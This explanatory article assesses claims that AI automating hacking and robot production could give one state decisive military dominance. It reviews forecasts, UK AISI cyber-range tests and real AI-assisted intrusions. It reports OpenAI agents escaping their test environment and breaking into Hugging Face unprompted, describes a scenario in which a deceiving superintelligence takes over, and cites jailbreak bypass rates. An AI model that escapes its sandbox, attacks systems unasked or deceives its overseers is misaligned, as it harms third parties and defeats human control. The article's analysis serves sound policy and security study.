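# Military consequences of AI that automates cyber operations and robot production

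## What is claimed, and by whom

Some AI developers, strategists and forecasters claim that the first state to control AI far more capable than human experts could defeat any other state. In the strongest form of the claim, even a nuclear-armed rival would be unable to resist. The leading state would shut down the rival's armed forces and infrastructure through computer networks, and would build robots, drones and missile interceptors faster than any rival could. Such AI does not yet exist, and the people who make this forecast disagree about how capable it would have to be.

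### Terms

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer cannot take it back. An *AI agent* is a model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, for example by searching a network, writing a program and trying again when the program fails.

*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, and it remains hypothetical. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, bases his argument on a somewhat lower level of capability. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body but can operate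 existing robots and laboratory equipment. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

A *cyber operation* uses computer access to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. It usually exploits a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or configuration that lets an outsider do what the owner did not intend. The most important wartime targets include *industrial control systems*, the computers that run physical equipment such as power stations, pumps and pipelines.

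An *industrial explosion* is growth in physical output that accelerates once machines can build more machines with little or no human labour. Economists describe such growth by its *doubling time*, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30 percent.

The remaining terms come from strategy. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The usual obstacle to such a lead is a *second-strike force*, the nuclear weapons a state expects to have left for retaliation after an attack. *Counterforce* is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command rather than on its cities. A state makes a *preventive attack* to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage.

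### The versions of the claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, published one of the fullest versions of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a state with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the smartest human, and have them develop weapons. He expects them to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The results he lists include superhuman hacking, which could cripple much of an adversary's military force, and armies of robots and autonomous drones.

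Aschenbrenner argues that robot armies depend on AI first solving robotics. Machines could then do physical labour too, and robot factories would multiply. The leader in AI would have better weapons and many more of them, including millions of missile interceptors and "billions of drones". He compares the resulting military gap to the one between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991.

To support the billions of drones, Aschenbrenner offers a growth rate for the whole economy rather than a count of factories, materials or energy. He thinks growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year, but concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow things down. This growth rate fits poorly with his argument that a lead of mere months could be decisive. At 30 percent a year, a country six months ahead of an otherwise equal rival would have only about 14 percent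 more output. Robot production alone could grow much faster than the economy around it. But when Aschenbrenner describes victory with a lead of months, he mostly leaves out the factories and relies on hacking, "more limited drone swarms" and new biological weapons. So the claim has a fast version that depends mainly on software and a slower one in which the leader has years to build.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a more guarded version of the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper lists possible "superweapons" that AI might make available, including next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly and comprehensively destroy a state's critical infrastructure. It places both in the lower of two tiers, "subnuclear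 dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. The higher tier, a "strategic monopoly", would also overturn the nuclear balance. The paper suggests this could come from other breakthroughs, such as a way to find submarines or a defence that stops ballistic missiles. Aschenbrenner treats hacking, drones and nuclear disarmament as a single package, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could have the first two and still face a rival able to destroy its cities.

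*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes a fictional American company that automates its own AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence that December, though the scenario's forecasts carry wide uncertainty about the speed. In late summer, China is two months behind, and its leaders conclude that small differences in AI capability will soon mean critical gaps in military capability. The scenario's summary argues that, by default, the leading country accumulates a decisive technological and military advantage, so the race ends in war, a deal or "effective surrender". In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander expects that AI will frighten people with hacking before it frightens them with biological weapons, partly because AI has improved so quickly at programming.

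Amodei made the claim in three essays in 2026. In January he wrote that a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, controlled by powerful AI on board and coordinated by a still more powerful AI, "could be an unbeatable army". He wrote that research by powerful AI could make one country's drones far better than anyone else's and speed up their manufacture. He also thought that sufficiently powerful AI could probably compromise any computer system in the world. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagined a country of 100 million geniuses, of whom 10 million could work on drone manufacture, 10 million on weapons research and 10 million on military strategy. He suggested that a nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

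Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, applies the argument to China. He warns that a Chinese lead would endanger the world because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would risk losing control of their AI. If they avoided that risk, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

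Amodei heads a company that sells the technology he says is important, which is a reason to examine the steps of his argument closely. He hedges those steps himself, writing in the January essay that he does not intend to communicate "certainty or even likelihood".

A milder claim circulates among policymakers. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the most advanced models are the foundation for both military cyber operations and advanced manufacturing. This does not imply that either would let one country subdue another.

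### The argument in six premises

None of these texts lays out the reasoning as a formal argument. Put together, it needs something like the following:

1. AI automates intrusion. Agents find vulnerabilities and break into systems faster, more cheaply and in more places at once than human teams can.
2. Intrusion disables what matters. The attacker turns access into damage to power, communications, command or weapons, and the damage lasts long enough to affect a war.
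3. AI automates production. Machines take over enough of the design, factory work and construction that human labour no longer limits the output of robots and weapons.
4. Production becomes military power. The leader can move its machines to the fight, supply them, keep control of them and overcome the defences they meet.
5. Nuclear weapons do not cancel the advantage. The leader can neutralise its rival's second-strike force, or can win without ever giving the rival a clear occasion to use it.
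6. The lead lasts long enough to use. The leader acts before rivals copy the technology, steal it or find a counter.

Hacking and production are separate routes to the same end, so refuting one does not refute the other. The fast version of the claim relies on hacking and could still hold if robot factories multiply slowly, while easily restored power grids would leave the slow version, which relies on production, intact. Both routes require the lead to last. Without the premise about nuclear weapons, both would achieve only what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance, which would still be an enormous change in world politics.

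There is also an unstated premise that the state controls its own AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, surveyed expert statements and named this family of views the "dominance doctrine". They identify the belief in control as central to it, and as what distinguishes it from an "extinction doctrine" that expects much the same capabilities but no one in charge of them. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the United States builds robots very quickly with the help of a superintelligence that is deceiving it, and the AI kills everyone once it has enough robots to do without people. The premises about production hold in that ending, but the United States gains nothing because it does not control the AI.

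### Which premises need superintelligence

Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. He also treats the Anthropic model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that the best models now pose real risks to critical infrastructure and national security. The same year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller.

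Systems like these are therefore enough for a modest form of the premise about intrusion. AI has already led attacks, some of them for state-sponsored espionage, as Amodei noted in January. Only the extreme form, in which AI can enter any system at will, requires much more capable systems.

A present-day system might help an attacker cause an outage, but the claim depends on many targets failing together and staying down. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks et al. both attribute damage on that scale to far more advanced AI. Even Amodei, who expects AI-led cyberattacks to become an unprecedented threat, considers them much less likely to kill people than biological attacks and sees some hope that defenders could keep pace.

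Automated production needs robots that can do most factory and construction work, which depends on machinery as much as on intelligence. It does not strictly require superintelligence, but proponents expect it to happen fast because they think superintelligence would quickly solve robotics and then design and run the factories. The military use of large numbers of drones requires the least new AI, because drones are already central to the war in Ukraine. The step from useful drones to an unbeatable army remains speculative.

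The nuclear premise depends most on hypothetical AI. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably disarm a nuclear power before that country could retaliate, while Amodei says only that he is "not totally sure" the deterrent would hold.

How long a lead lasts depends more on the gap between rivals than on their absolute capability. The proponents expect the gap to widen once AI does most AI research, because each generation of models will then help build the next. Amodei uses this to answer the objection that rivals would develop countermeasures. He grants that drones can fight drones and AI can defend networks, but argues that only a country with comparably powerful AI could field such defences. This is a good reply if the rival is far behind, but a weaker one if rivals stay close. Theft could keep them close. Aschenbrenner considers security at American AI companies so poor that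 China could steal their algorithms or finished models, and *AI 2027* includes such a theft.

### The doubters

The broadest doubt comes from people whom Amadori and colleagues group under a "replacement doctrine". They expect AI to take over many human tasks and do them faster and more cheaply, but they deny that it will produce military technology that would let one actor prevail over all others.

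Bauschard accepts that the United States must keep up with China, but objects that Amodei asserts that a better model would lead to military domination without showing how. He asks what exactly a country would lead in, by how much and for how long, and points out that somebody still has to source the minerals, build the factories and move the drones to the front. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, adds that the United States has fallen far behind China in robots and drones. This strengthens the objection, because the country with the best models may not be the one with the factories.

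Beijing disputes the purpose of the warning. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who condemned "fearmongering" in response to Amodei's September essay. But China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, agrees with Amodei on at least the first premise. The same report describes an essay in which Chen wrote that "certain nations and organizations" can now use AI to discover vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, posing serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

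## How much of a cyber operation AI can carry out

The best AI models can now carry out most stages of an attack on an ordinary company network without help. A British government institute has tested models on simulated company networks, and criminals and spies have used them on real ones. There is much less evidence that models can succeed against networks with alert defenders, or make a particular target fail at a particular time, as a military planner would want.

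### The stages of an operation

Attackers go through much the same stages with AI as without it. They study the target, get in, spread through the network, keep their access, and then carry out their objective. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division says in OODA Loop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter* that attacks still follow the same basic steps, but at "an incredible speed".

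Reconnaissance means working out which computers an organisation exposes to the internet, what software they run and who works there. It used to take analysts a lot of time, and studying many organisations at once took many analysts. An AI agent can scan continuously. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that one group used an automated system to map and scan organisations across Asia between late August and early October 2026. Thoroughness probably matters as much as speed. ARTEX is a freely available program that directs AI agents. The FBI considers it especially good at finding weaknesses in systems that people overlook, such as partner portals and old services, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*.

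An attacker gets in by deceiving an employee, using a stolen password or exploiting a vulnerability. Deception used to need people who could write convincingly in the victim's language. In 2025, North Korean groups were using Google's Gemini model to get around this requirement, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*. Writing an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, needed scarcer skills. In November 2026, Google described a system called exploit_agent that looked for the flaws behind newly published software fixes, then wrote and launched exploits with no human involved. But many AI-written exploits do not work. After fixes for two flaws in PHP, a common web programming language, came out on 21 October, hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching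 exploits* (2026).

Attackers rarely reach a network's most valuable computers first. They have to gain more privileges and move towards those machines, which used to take an experienced specialist who could improvise. Agents now do this unaided in tests, and they sometimes do it quickly in real attacks. The FBI found that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, though International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that this was the fastest case rather than the average.

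An intruder who wants to keep access to a network has to avoid notice. A spy may want to stay for years, and an armed force may want to keep its access until a war begins. Both have to look like ordinary users and do so little that nobody investigates. There is less evidence of AI doing this well than of AI breaking in. Google found that the server holding exploit_agent also held scripts for keeping access, but also that current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

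The last stage depends on what the attacker wants. Thieves have to sort through what they have taken, which used to require people who knew the subject and could read the language. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a server, found by Google, on which an automated system organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including access keys for cloud and AI services. Sabotage requires different knowledge, especially when the target is an industrial control system, and most of the AI operations that investigators have publicly described are thefts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, an AI-powered hack of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions preceded an outage of several days in some online services. This may be an exception, but victims also cause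 outages themselves when they shut systems down to contain an intruder.

### Tests on simulated networks

The most careful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for a model to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

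AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

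Even a small chance of failure at each step can make a long operation likely to fail. If a model gets one chance at each of 32 equally hard steps and succeeds at each 96 percent of the time, it will complete all 32 in about 27 percent of attempts (0.96^32 ≈ 0.27). With a 99 percent success rate per step, it will complete them in about 72 percent of attempts. This is a rough approximation, because real agents can go back and retry steps, and some steps are much harder than others. But it helps explain how a modest improvement can take a model from rarely finishing an operation to usually finishing it.

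"The Last Ones" was also an easy target in important ways. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems".

To measure the trend, AISI uses a different set of shorter, self-contained tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the task length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The revision raises the implied growth from about 2.8-fold a year to about 5.9-fold.

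Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one because its tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text the models could process on each task. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The doubling time up to February looks fairly solid. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and software engineering results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

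AISI spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range simulated a company that did sensitive research and had strict controls on accounts and internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. Unlike the earlier range, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. According to Engadget, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

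On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardened cyber range by gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI gave the agents the objective but no further guidance. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

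The conditions again favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work. The network had no cloud services, no real users and no security team, human or automated, to respond to an intrusion. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation. The most serious problem was a configuration error that let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. AISI acknowledges that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise", as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of how well the Astra models spread through a network, but much weaker evidence of how well they get into one.

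AISI nonetheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It reasons that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could all improve the models' performance. That is true, but the results are not a floor for performance on a defended network, where a competent security team could make the same models do much worse.

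Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. One reason is that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

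OpenAI had reached a similar view of its own model in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities* describes two ways to qualify. The first is to independently develop working *zero-day* exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, against many well-protected real systems. The second is to plan and carry out an entire attack on a difficult target, given only a high-level goal.

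Some outside evidence supports the first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days in widely used software and mobile systems, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. The Zero Energy result is more relevant to the second. AISI's researchers think it supports the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). However, the test began inside the network, so it did not show a model carrying out an entire attack.

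The rating describes the model without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of prompts meant to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those refusals should stop many criminals, though roughly one prompt in twelve still worked. They would not stop a government that ran its own model without safeguards.

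### Operations against real targets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what it called the first documented case of an espionage operation run mostly by AI. Suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including banks, chemical companies and government agencies. They breached several. Anthropic said AI had automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to Newsmax's *Foreign Spies Deploying AI in Cyberattacks* (2025). This is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't measure how difficult the remaining work was.

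In July 2026, OpenAI agents used exposed credentials and software vulnerabilities to escape their testing environment and break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. This is good evidence that agents can break into a real technology company. It is weaker evidence that a state could direct them at a target of its choice, because nobody had directed these agents to attack Hugging Face.

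Most of the other recent cases involve ARTEX, a tool its developer released in July 2026 for *penetration testing*, which means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, a human operator supplies a target and an objective, and ARTEX divides the work among AI agents. It has no AI model of its own and can connect to American or Chinese ones. The developer withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

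The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used the ARTEX program since at least August "to automate multiple phases of cyber intrusions at machine speed", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The institutions lacked basic protections such as a second login check, International Business Times reports. In a separate case, South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations that had yielded about 8.2 million records.

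A larger operation in October went through ConnectWise, which supplies IT management software. The attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers, and the security firm Huntress found that they had compromised at least 162. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes only attempted sign-ins, which fits Huntress's much lower count, although The Vanguard USA says the attackers gained access to all 2,250. Microsoft attributes the operation to a group aligned with China.

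Accounts of another suspected Chinese operation differ even more. iAfrica, citing the security company CrowdStrike, reports that an espionage group CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. The counts may cover different periods or use different definitions of a target. Nine breaches out of 200 attempts would be a success rate of under 5 percent, while 140 would be 70 percent, so the case is better evidence of how widely one group can attack than of how often it succeeds.

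In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of AI in attackers' work. As of September, the group had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. It later found exploit_agent, the first case in which Google saw attackers automate both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without a human in the loop. The tool was on a server that its operator had left exposed, alongside data stolen from victims. A comment in Russian described it as a pilot. The operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, which are not among the best-defended targets in Europe. Google distinguishes this case from an attack that is autonomous at every stage, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*.

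These cases probably overrepresent careless operators. Investigators learned about exploit_agent because somebody left a server open, and much of what they know about ARTEX comes from control panels that anyone could find on the internet. A capable intelligence service could be using AI more effectively than any group in the public record, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that one is.

### What automation changes

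AI makes each attempt cheaper, so an attacker can afford to fail often. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run costs $168, less than a day of a specialist's time. If each attempt on a network has a 30 percent chance of success, as Mythos Preview's first results suggest for "The Last Ones", then ten independent attempts have about a 97 percent chance of at least one success. This holds only if a failed attempt doesn't make later ones harder. On a real network, the first clumsy attempt may alert the defenders and reduce the other nine attempts' chances of success.

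Automation also shortens operations. In the second quarter of 2026, a criminal took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials, using an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* notes that such speed and scale are typical of larger groups with more resources. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, thinks attackers are mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, not necessarily inventing new methods.

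The number of operations a group can run at once depends on how much of the work people still have to do. If humans do 20 percent of the work, the same staff can run about five times as many operations as before. At 10 percent, they can run about ten times as many. Computing capacity becomes the main limit only when the human share approaches zero, so automating the last tenth of the work could matter more than automating the first half. None of the espionage cases above reached that point, because people still chose the targets.

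At that point an AI workforce grows very differently from a human one. AISI defines an expert cyber task as one that could demand up to ten years of work experience (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). A government that wants twice as many experts has to hire them away from other employers or wait years for new ones. It can double its AI agents by doubling its computing capacity, and every copy starts with the full set of skills. When the model improves, so does every agent. A thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would come to $168,000, and with enough computers about half of them would finish within 15.4 hours.

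The operator also needs much less skill. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Small groups therefore probably gain more from today's tools, relative to what they could do before, than major powers that already employ skilled hackers.

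Google considers the price of leading models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, and some attackers get around it by theft. Amazon observed a "self-sustaining" operation in which attackers used stolen access keys to pay for the AI that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA. A government could buy the computing capacity, but would have to divert it from other uses, including the AI research meant to keep it ahead.

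Copies also tend to fail together. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, and running more copies of it would probably not have helped. A team of people with different training would try more varied approaches. Identical agents may also leave similar traces, so a defender who learns to recognise one can more easily recognise the rest. A criminal can tolerate this because there are always other victims, but an armed force that launches thousands of copies in one coordinated attack risks losing most of them to a single countermeasure.

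### Reliability, stealth and unfamiliar systems

All 12 attempts succeeded, but they were all on one network. Even for that network, the result is statistically compatible (at 95 percent confidence) with a failure rate as high as 22 percent. Nobody knows how the rate would vary across hundreds of different networks. Haigh warns that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation.

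Criminals can tolerate this uncertainty more easily than militaries can. In the ConnectWise operation, the attackers compromised perhaps 7 percent of the customers they targeted, which still gave them 162 victims. A military attacker might need 20 particular networks to fail on the same night. If it had a 90 percent chance of disabling each one, and the chances were independent, all 20 would fail only about 12 percent of the time. A real war plan might succeed with fewer, but unlike mass theft, it would still depend on specific targets.

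There is even less evidence about stealth. Neither "The Last Ones" nor Zero Energy had a security team, and Haigh says the December results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attacking AI succeeded between 0 and 55 percent of the time once an automated defender began changing the network's settings during the attack. Alias Robotics promotes its own defensive software, so the claim needs independent confirmation. Even if it is correct, a power grid would be poorly protected if 55 percent of attacks succeeded. Google expects attackers' tools to become stealthier as the models improve. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should show how much of the models' present success depends on the absence of defenders.

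The third gap concerns unfamiliar systems. Zero Energy was a Windows network, and models are trained on an enormous amount of writing about Windows. AI does help people with technology that is new to them, as when a suspected Chinese group used Gemini in 2025 to learn about cloud systems it did not seem to know well. Models can also find faults in live software that nobody prepared as a test. AISI reports that they helped its staff find and fix several real problems during a two-week exercise on a staging copy of its own research platform. But those staff knew the platform and could check the models' output. An agent attacking a military command network might have no documentation or practice copy, and it could not count on a second try.

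## From breaking into networks to disabling infrastructure

An intruder who controls a power company's office computers may still be unable to cut the power, because the equipment that moves electricity, water and fuel is usually on separate networks. Attackers have often needed months or years to learn how to disrupt this equipment, and most of the power cuts they caused lasted hours. AI has made breaking in easier, but a decisive attack would also have to do more damage than operators can quickly repair.

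### Why access is not yet damage

Industrial sites vary much more than office networks, most of which run the same few products. Two water plants may use controllers from different makers and different decades, with settings that an engineer changed by hand years ago. An attacker who has worked out how to disrupt one plant still has a lot to learn about the next.

Causing physical effects also requires engineering knowledge. Intruders who reach a controller may easily find the command that opens a valve, but predicting what the plant will do next is harder, because that depends on pressures, temperatures and safety devices that may have no network connection. A badly chosen command may do nothing, or it may trigger a safety shutdown from which the plant restarts the next day.

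Computer commands can destroy machines. In a 2007 test, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government lab, used them to wreck a large diesel generator. A large power transformer can take more than a year to replace, so an attack that ruined many transformers would be far worse than one that only switched them off. It would also be harder, because grids have protective equipment meant to prevent such damage.

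An intruder's access to a network doesn't last. Operators change passwords, install updates and replace old computers, usually without knowing that an intruder relied on what they changed. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) note that small changes can end this access if the attacker fails to notice them. They quote the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, as saying in a 2017 report that nobody can store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed".

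Finally, operators respond to attacks by disconnecting infected machines, restoring systems from backups and sending crews to work switches by hand. How well this works depends on whether a utility still has enough people who know how to run the equipment manually, and many utilities have cut those jobs.

### What past attacks achieved

The best-documented operations against infrastructure all predate capable AI agents.

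| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Several years | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges out of use | Months |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | At least six months | About 225,000 customers without power | One to six hours for power, months for some control equipment |
| Ukrainian grid, December 2016 | Several months or more | Part of Kyiv without power | About an hour |
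| Viasat, February 2022 | Not publicly established | Tens of thousands of satellite modems disabled | Days for the network, weeks or longer for many users |
| Volt Typhoon, United States, disclosed 2023 | Up to five years or more of access | No known disruption | No outage to repair, but long searches for intruders |

Stuxnet was a program, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the staff normal readings. It used four zero-days in Windows (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*), but these only helped it spread. To break the centrifuges, its makers had to understand both the machines and the plant's controllers, and they reportedly tested the program on real centrifuges of the same type. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and was soon enriching more uranium than before.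 The attackers had an easier task than a war planner would, because they did not need a particular centrifuge to fail on a particular day.

In Ukraine in 2015, Russian hackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies and cut the power. They also disabled computers and some of the equipment that let staff control substations remotely, so crews went to the substations and restored power by hand. Another attack in 2016 used a program built to communicate directly with grid equipment, which in principle made it reusable elsewhere. The security analyst Joe Slowik later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective devices, probably so that the grid would suffer physical damage when operators turned it back on. That attempt failed because of a programming mistake. The outage lasted an hour, but it might have lasted far longer if the attempt had worked.

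The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company whose service the Ukrainian military used, was much better timed, beginning about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border. The attackers used the network's own management system to disable modems across Europe, including some that Russia had no obvious reason to attack. About 5,800 German wind turbines lost remote monitoring but kept generating electricity. Viasat had to send out tens of thousands of new modems. Ukraine's government and army kept working through other channels. Bahrami and colleagues judge that Russia's other opening attacks on communications and energy were limited in scale and quickly repaired.

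Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that broke into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had kept access to some victims' office systems for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis. It mostly used tools that were already on the networks, which made its activity look like that of ordinary staff. This is good evidence that intruders can keep access for years, but nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many of the group's footholds lead to industrial equipment, or how many would still work in a crisis.

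Several attacks on Iran, which Bahrami and colleagues attribute to Israel, fit this pattern of brief, one-off disruption less well. In October 2021 an attack disabled about 80 percent of Iran's more than 4,300 petrol stations, and in December 2023 another disabled about 70 percent, even though Iran had had two years to improve its defences. An attack on a steel mill in 2022 started a fire. Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI makes it practical to keep so many kinds of access ready at once. However, the 2021 and 2022 attacks came before AI agents could do much of this work, so they mainly show what skilled people can do. During the 12-day war of June 2025, the attacks on an Iranian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange came days after the first airstrikes, and aircraft did most of the damage.

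A cyber operation briefly cut power in Caracas in January 2026 as American forces entered Venezuela. It took effect on a military timetable, which the sceptics doubt attackers can manage reliably. Bahrami and colleagues still classify it as support for the special forces who carried out the mission, and point out that a single success doesn't show that the United States could repeat it.

### Speed, intensity and control

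Lennart Maschmeyer's 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma* offers a general explanation for why cyber operations disappoint. It compares them to the work of undercover agents, who produce effects by secretly using an opponent's own institutions. Hackers likewise depend on systems that belong to someone else, and they have to stay hidden until they act. Maschmeyer explains in Lawfare that a victim who finds them can revoke passwords, repair the flaw they used and remove the malicious software.

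Maschmeyer argues that these conditions force attackers to trade three things against one another:

- *Speed* is the time from the start of an operation to its effect.
- *Intensity* combines the severity of the effect on each target with the number of targets.
- *Control* is the attacker's command over the systems it has entered and over what happens when it uses them.

Attackers usually have to trade off speed, severity and control over the effects. An attacker that moves quickly has less time to study the target, so it will probably do less damage or cause effects it did not intend. An attacker that wants severe effects at many sites has to study more equipment and hide in more places, which takes longer and makes it more likely to be discovered.

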